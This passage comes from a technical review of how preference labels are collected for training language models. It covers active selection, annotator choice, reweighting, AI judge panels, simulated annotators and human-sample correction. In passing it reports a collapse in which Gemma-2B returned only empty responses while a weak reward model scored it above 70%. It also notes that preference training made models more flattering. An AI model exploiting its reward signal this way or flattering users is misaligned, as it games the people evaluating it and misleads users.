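Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the nine seconds with random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback when another model supplies the labels cheaply. It would hardly matter with human labels, because 172 more seconds on a processor that rents for, say, $4 an hour cost about 19 cents, less than the price of one human comparison. Even that small expense is justified only if active selection brings some benefit.

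The one benefit Oh and colleagues found was that active selection helped protect Gemma-2B from occasional collapse when weaker reward models supplied the harmlessness labels. With random selection, the model's accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another, but it hardly changed with active selection. The averages come from three runs that differed greatly, so they reflect a few collapses rather than a steady decline. In one collapse, Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty responses, yet its measured win rate was above 70%. A Llama model trained with the weakest reward model showed a similar pattern, but the protection was much smaller with stronger judges.

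These results conflict with the one-sixth saving less than they seem to. Both groups looked for pairs with large predicted gaps, but they chose from very different candidates. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of widely varying ability, so a good rule could find large gaps that random selection would usually miss. Oh and colleagues had only the current model's own responses, which were probably much more alike. Online training also makes random selection a stronger baseline, because even a random pair shows what the model is writing now. Zhao and Jun's experiment differs from both because they chose from a fixed set of human comparisons and measured the accuracy of a reward model.

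In ActiveUltraFeedback, too, selecting for uncertainty alone did worse than random selection for DPO. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and acknowledge that methods based on diversity might behave differently, so their results aren't evidence against D-optimal design. Active selection looks most promising when labels are expensive and the candidates are fixed and varied. A developer who trains online on a model's own responses should start with random selection and switch to active selection only if a pilot with the same number of labels shows a gain.

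### Choosing who should label

All these methods choose what to label and treat the annotators as interchangeable. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) add a second choice. After selecting an item, their system selects one person to label it. They compared random selection of annotators with three other strategies:

- **Label minority** finds the least common label so far and asks the person who has used it most. If "unsafe" is rare, the next conversation goes to whoever has called the most conversations unsafe.
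- **Semantic diversity** asks the person whose previous items were least like the new one.
- **Representation diversity** describes each person by the items they have labelled and the labels they gave, then asks the person least similar to the others available.

They tested the strategies on DICES, which has about 73 safety labels per conversation, by revealing existing labels one at a time. They trained a small language model to predict the distribution of raters' labels. The table shows the results when items were chosen at random. Lower divergence means the predictions were closer to the raters' actual labels.

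| Strategy | Divergence from all raters together | Divergence for the worst-predicted tenth of raters | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every label | 0.105 | 0.479 | – |
| Random annotator | 0.100 | 0.453 | 37% |
| Label minority | 0.101 | 0.450 | 33% |
| Semantic diversity | 0.103 | 0.447 | 36% |
| Representation diversity | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30% |

Random selection already saved more than a third of the labels, so the saving doesn't depend on choosing annotators cleverly. Only representation diversity clearly changed which raters the model predicted well. With it, the model predicted the worst-off raters much better but the overall distribution worse, and developers have to judge that trade-off for themselves. Label minority hardly improved predictions for the worst-off raters here.

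The strategies need a large and varied pool of annotators. On a dataset of tweets labelled for moral content, they saved at most 6% of the labels, and the results for the worst-off annotators barely differed. Each tweet had only about four labels, so there were few annotators to choose from. The simulation also assumes that the ideal annotator is available, but in a real project that person may be offline or have left.

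Label minority would also need adapting for preference data, because "response A" refers to a different reply in each conversation, whereas "unsafe" always means the same thing. Developers would instead have to track something like how often each person chooses the religious reply. The strategy also doesn't distinguish people with a thoughtful minority view from someone who clicks "unsafe" every time, so developers should use it only after checking for careless work.

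### Correcting a sample that an algorithm chose

Active selection deliberately produces an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses, each with one from a new model and one from an old model. The new model wins 50% of the time on 1,000 divisive pairs and 80% of the time on the other 9,000, so its true win rate is 77%. If an algorithm collects half of its 1,000 labels on the divisive pairs, the win rate in the sample will be 65%.

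The correction is to weight each label by one over the probability that the algorithm would select that item:

$$\text{estimated average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

N is the number of items in the whole set, y_i is the label (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), and π_i is the selection probability. The algorithm selected half of the divisive pairs, so each of their labels gets a weight of 2. It selected one in 18 of the other pairs, so each of their labels gets a weight of 18. The estimate is (500 × 2 × 0.5 + 500 × 18 × 0.8)/10,000, or 77%. Unequal weighting reduces precision, as it does in surveys, so the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 610 equally weighted ones.

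Choosing annotators by algorithm causes the same kind of bias. Suppose a fifth of the pool labels 60% of conversations unsafe and the rest label 20% unsafe, for an average of 28%. If the label minority strategy assigns half of the work to the first group, the unsafe rate rises to 40%. Weighting the first group's labels by 0.4 and the others' by 1.6 brings it back to 28%.

Like survey weights, these can't make up for labels that nobody collected, so every item and every annotator needs some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-ranked item gives the others none. Developers can avoid this by giving high-ranked items a higher chance of selection, but not a certain one, and recording the probabilities at the time. Weighting by demographic group afterwards doesn't correct for which members of each group were selected. If the algorithm picks the strictest women in the pool, women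 will still look stricter than they are, even with the right total weight.

In training, weights for items matter when groups disagree, because a pooled reward model can't match the true split of opinion on every pair and its scores depend on which pairs people see. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The largest predicted gap is between B and C, so a rule that looks for large gaps would keep comparing those two and rarely compare A with B, the comparison that shows most people prefer A. If a model could match the true split on every pair, labelling some pairs more often wouldn't mislead it, and weights for items would only add noise. Weights for annotators would still matter, because asking one group more often changes the split on every pair.

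Statistical guarantees can also fail when earlier labels determine which items come next. Zhao and Jun's second, more theoretical algorithm deals with this by collecting new labels for all the pairs it selected and fitting the final model only to the new labels, which roughly doubles the cost. A cheaper safeguard is to choose some items and annotators at random and use their labels only for evaluation.

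## Using language models in place of diverse annotators

Weighting cannot make up for missing answers, but a language model can generate answers on anyone's behalf. In the simplest setup, one model judges every pair of responses, as in ActiveUltraFeedback. A panel combines the votes of several models. Developers can also tell a model to answer as a 60-year-old religious woman from Brazil would, or give it one person's past choices or written values and ask what that person would choose. A simulated annotator is a model asked to judge as a particular person or group would.

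At about a cent per comparison, a developer could simulate annotators for every combination of age, gender, ethnicity and education, and repeat each label a thousand times. But the labels have to match the spread of human judgements as well as their average. Suppose people split 70 to 30 in favour of response A. A model that always picks A agrees with the majority every time but hides the disagreement. A simulated pool that picks A 70% of the time has the right spread, but may assign the dissenting answers to the wrong people. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model learns the overall distribution of experts' opinions but not what drives their judgements of particular cases. Repeating each label also measures the model's consistency rather than people's.

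### How many people 32 models can replace

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models labelled 3,000 items, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The items came from three tasks. Two involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third involves choosing which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

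Their main measure is the number of randomly chosen human labels that would match people's split of opinion as closely as the panel does:

$$\text{effective size}=\frac{\sum_i\left(1-\lVert h_i\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_i\lVert p_i-h_i\rVert^2}$$

Here h_i lists the shares of people who chose each label for item *i*, and p_i lists the shares of models. The numerator is the expected squared error of one human label per item, and the denominator is the panel's squared error. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, one human label has an expected error of 0.42. If all 32 models choose A, their error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the panel is worth 0.42/0.18, or about 2.3 people, the same as a single model that chooses A.

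The table shows the results, along with a check on 1,000 online comments that a different panel of 32 models judged for toxicity.

| Task | Matching people's split of opinion | Variety of the models' errors | Votes on a single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 3.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Choosing an explanation | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
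| Toxic comments | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The middle column is higher because models can make many different errors and still, on average, differ greatly from human opinion. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise the first three figures in the main column only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

Averaging removes mistakes that judges make independently. If every judge overrates confident legal summaries with invented precedents, the panel will too, however large it is. When the errors of each pair of judges have the same correlation ρ, *n* judges are worth

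$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As an illustration, 32 judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the formula is separate from Li and colleagues' main measure, because it counts errors against a single right answer. They used it only for the last column of the table.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. On a set of preference pairs with known answers, the nine were worth 2.0 votes. The panel chose correctly on 92.7% of those pairs, and its best member on 95.5%. When all nine models agreed on the label for a sentence pair, most people had chosen a different label in 9% of cases. Kohli estimates that human panels would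 also be worth only four to six votes by the same formula, since people too make the same "errors" on items that divide them.

Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found a clearer benefit, with correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though together they beat every individual judge. Li and colleagues improved panels of five or seven by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised the main measure by 11% to 33% and slightly increased accuracy, but they tested the new panels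 on the same items they had used to choose them.

Agreement among AI judges is also poor evidence that people would agree with them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters per item on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, the correlation was 0.36 both between two models and between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between a model and a person was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two people. Comparing models with the raters' combined label can hide this gap. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that such comparisons often make AI judges appear to match or surpass people on software tasks where the human raters disagree.

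### Asking a model to speak for a group

Giving each copy of the model a different demographic profile might give the copies different points of view, so that they share fewer of these errors. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests this by comparing four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities.

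They found that models often misportray a group, giving answers closer to what outsiders imagine its members would say than to what members actually say. This happened most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For example, when asked for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The models also flattened groups: their answers varied less than the members' own. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

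Flattening appeared on every question, but misportrayal did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword something positively. These tasks most resemble preference labelling, so stereotyped opinions may be a smaller danger in labelling than in free conversation.

Post-training, which all four models had gone through, is a more plausible cause of flattening than the one Wang and colleagues give. They blame training that rewards the most likely text. This is doubtful because the usual training objective is best met when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so an ideal model would give minority answers as often as people do.

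Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a model that has had no post-training as a mixture of the many people who wrote its training text, and use a sample of someone's conversation to narrow the mixture down. They had seven of these models, and the assistant versions of each, continue human conversations from five English collections. On three collections, the original models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure where 1 means that their messages as a whole are indistinguishable from people's. The assistant versions scored much lower.

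In one conversation, the simulated user had a private list of wishes for a day out, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The person in the original conversation and the model without post-training both said they were alright. The assistant version replied with a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. In Kang and colleagues' "tandem" system, the model without post-training writes several messages and an assistant model chooses one without rewriting it. This kept most of the variety.

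This is good evidence about how people write, but it doesn't show how such a model would label preferences. The assistant versions were also told little more than to simulate a user, so a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap. More detail doesn't always help, though. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with demographic and personality details matched people's design preferences no better than personas with no features.

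### Asking for the share instead

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that when a model simulates people one at a time, their answers tend to cluster around the model's default. It recommends estimating the distribution of answers first and then assigning answers to the simulated people. The result fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models can describe distributions they cannot sample from.

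*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to take this approach seriously. The researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 group members per comment. One model's estimates for women were about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. They were also more accurate than the estimates of individual people given the same task. One person's label is a noisy guide to a group's average, so a model's more consistent estimate can be closer to that average even if it is somewhat biased.

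For a yes-or-no question, the share of people who say yes fully describes the spread of answers, so these estimates capture more of that spread than a single verdict does. But on a comment that splits a group 70 to 30, a share calculated from only three to five labels typically misses the true share by 20 to 26 percentage points. When Amin and colleagues used DICES, errors grew as groups became narrower or rarer, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The estimates are therefore least accurate for the people who are hardest to recruit. Asking the models to reason first made some estimates worse, because the models began to apply a definition of toxicity rather than predict people's answers.

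Training on real survey answers can make models better at predicting how groups respond. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that Suh and colleagues trained models on 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its survey responses, and reduced the gap between predicted and actual distributions by up to 46%.

### Simulating particular people

A person's own answers should predict their views better than their group does. Orlikowski and colleagues' results with annotator ID numbers suggested this, and Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) went further in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They built simulations of more than 1,000 Americans from interviews and surveys, and had the participants repeat the surveys two weeks later. The simulations matched people's survey answers 72.8% of the time, according to *Can Your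 AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

Another group's results look much worse. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" from more than 500 answers per person and tested them in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20, and the twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual. The two findings are compatible. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a simulation that always says yes will match 80% of them, but its answers won't correlate with who said no. For diverse feedback, the correlation is more relevant.

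*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both personalised training and simulated people on the same individuals. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama assistant. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third was personalised by learning ten extra input tokens for each participant during DPO, built from components that all participants shared. The fourth received a written profile of the participant in its prompt.

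| Model | Chosen after one response | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training on feedback from a varied group brought three-quarters of the gain in ratings, and individual tailoring added little. Some of the gain came from longer answers, which participants tended to prefer, though personalised training kept an advantage after adjustment for length. Both kinds of training also made the model more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. The poor result for profiles comes from small open models with simple prompts and short answers, and stronger models may use profiles better.

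Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, written values and instructions for an ideal AI. In one version, it ranked the four models from the participant's own conversations. In the other, it held new conversations first.

| Who ranked the models | Picked the participant's favourite | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
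|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| The participants | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |

Picking at random would find the favourite 25% of the time. Participants' ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so even people were far from perfectly consistent.

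The simulated users did much better when their results were averaged. Their overall scores for the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or more with people's, although comparing only four models is an easy test, and one version swapped the top two. A simulator can predict each person's rankings badly and still get the average about right over 1,855 sets of rankings. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which model most people like, but not for one who needs disaggregated data.

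Simulated users also chose different subjects. They favoured topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Conversations about emotional wellbeing varied the most among people, but the simulated ones were very similar to each other. Simulated users also flattered the models far more than people did, which changed how the models behaved. The models became more agreeable when people did, but less agreeable when simulated users did. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but simple method, and that newer ones may do better. For instance, *Mind the Gaps* (2026) trains a separate model for each cluster of similar people and reports better predictions for individuals, but has not yet shown that this method reproduces a population.

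### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Developers can combine cheap AI labels with a smaller human sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Li and colleagues cite, is a formal way to do this. An AI judge labels all *N* pairs, people label a random *n* of them, and the average difference between the two corrects the judge's result:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

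Here f is the AI label and y is the human label. Suppose a new model wins 70% of 10,000 pairs according to the AI judge's labels. On 500 pairs that people also label, it wins 71% by the judge's labels and 62% by the human labels. The corrected win rate is 70 − (71 − 62) = 61%.

The proportion of human labels developers can save depends on how well the judge predicts individual human labels. If AI labels cost nothing and developers scale the correction optimally, that proportion is the square of the correlation between AI and human labels. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures imply a saving of about 17% for checkable requirements and 4% for acceptable language. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

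Each group of annotators needs its own correction. If the judge overstates religious annotators' support for a reply by ten points and understates secular annotators' support by ten, the errors cancel in a pool with equal numbers of each, and the overall correction will be zero even though the estimates for both groups are wrong.

The formula also corrects only an average, whereas a reward model learns from individual labels. For training, developers can let the AI judge label the pairs it is confident about and send the rest to people. People may still disagree with a confident judge, as the unanimous mistakes in Kohli's panel show, so they should also label a random sample of the confident cases. Combining AI and human labels won't necessarily train a better model, as Banerjee and colleagues found when they split budgets.

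### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated annotators are useful for piloting. A few hundred AI labels can reveal confusing instructions or pairs of responses too similar to be worth showing to people. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because people still provide the final data. Models can also suggest viewpoints missing from a set of candidate responses. For most models, Wang and colleagues got the widest range of answers by using random personas, such as someone who owns a cat named George, and didn't need demographic labels. This kind of search can still miss some viewpoints, since simulated users avoid some of the subjects that people raise.

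AI judges can also label clear cases, such as whether a response followed a checkable instruction, if people audit a random sample. They can roughly rank finished models if developers vary the order in which the judge sees the models' outputs.

The evidence doesn't support using language models to measure how religious and secular people divide over replies to the grieving user, or to predict what one person would choose. They also can't stand in for a group that nobody recruited. A human sample could correct the models' errors, but a developer with no religious annotators has no human answers to check the simulated ones against.
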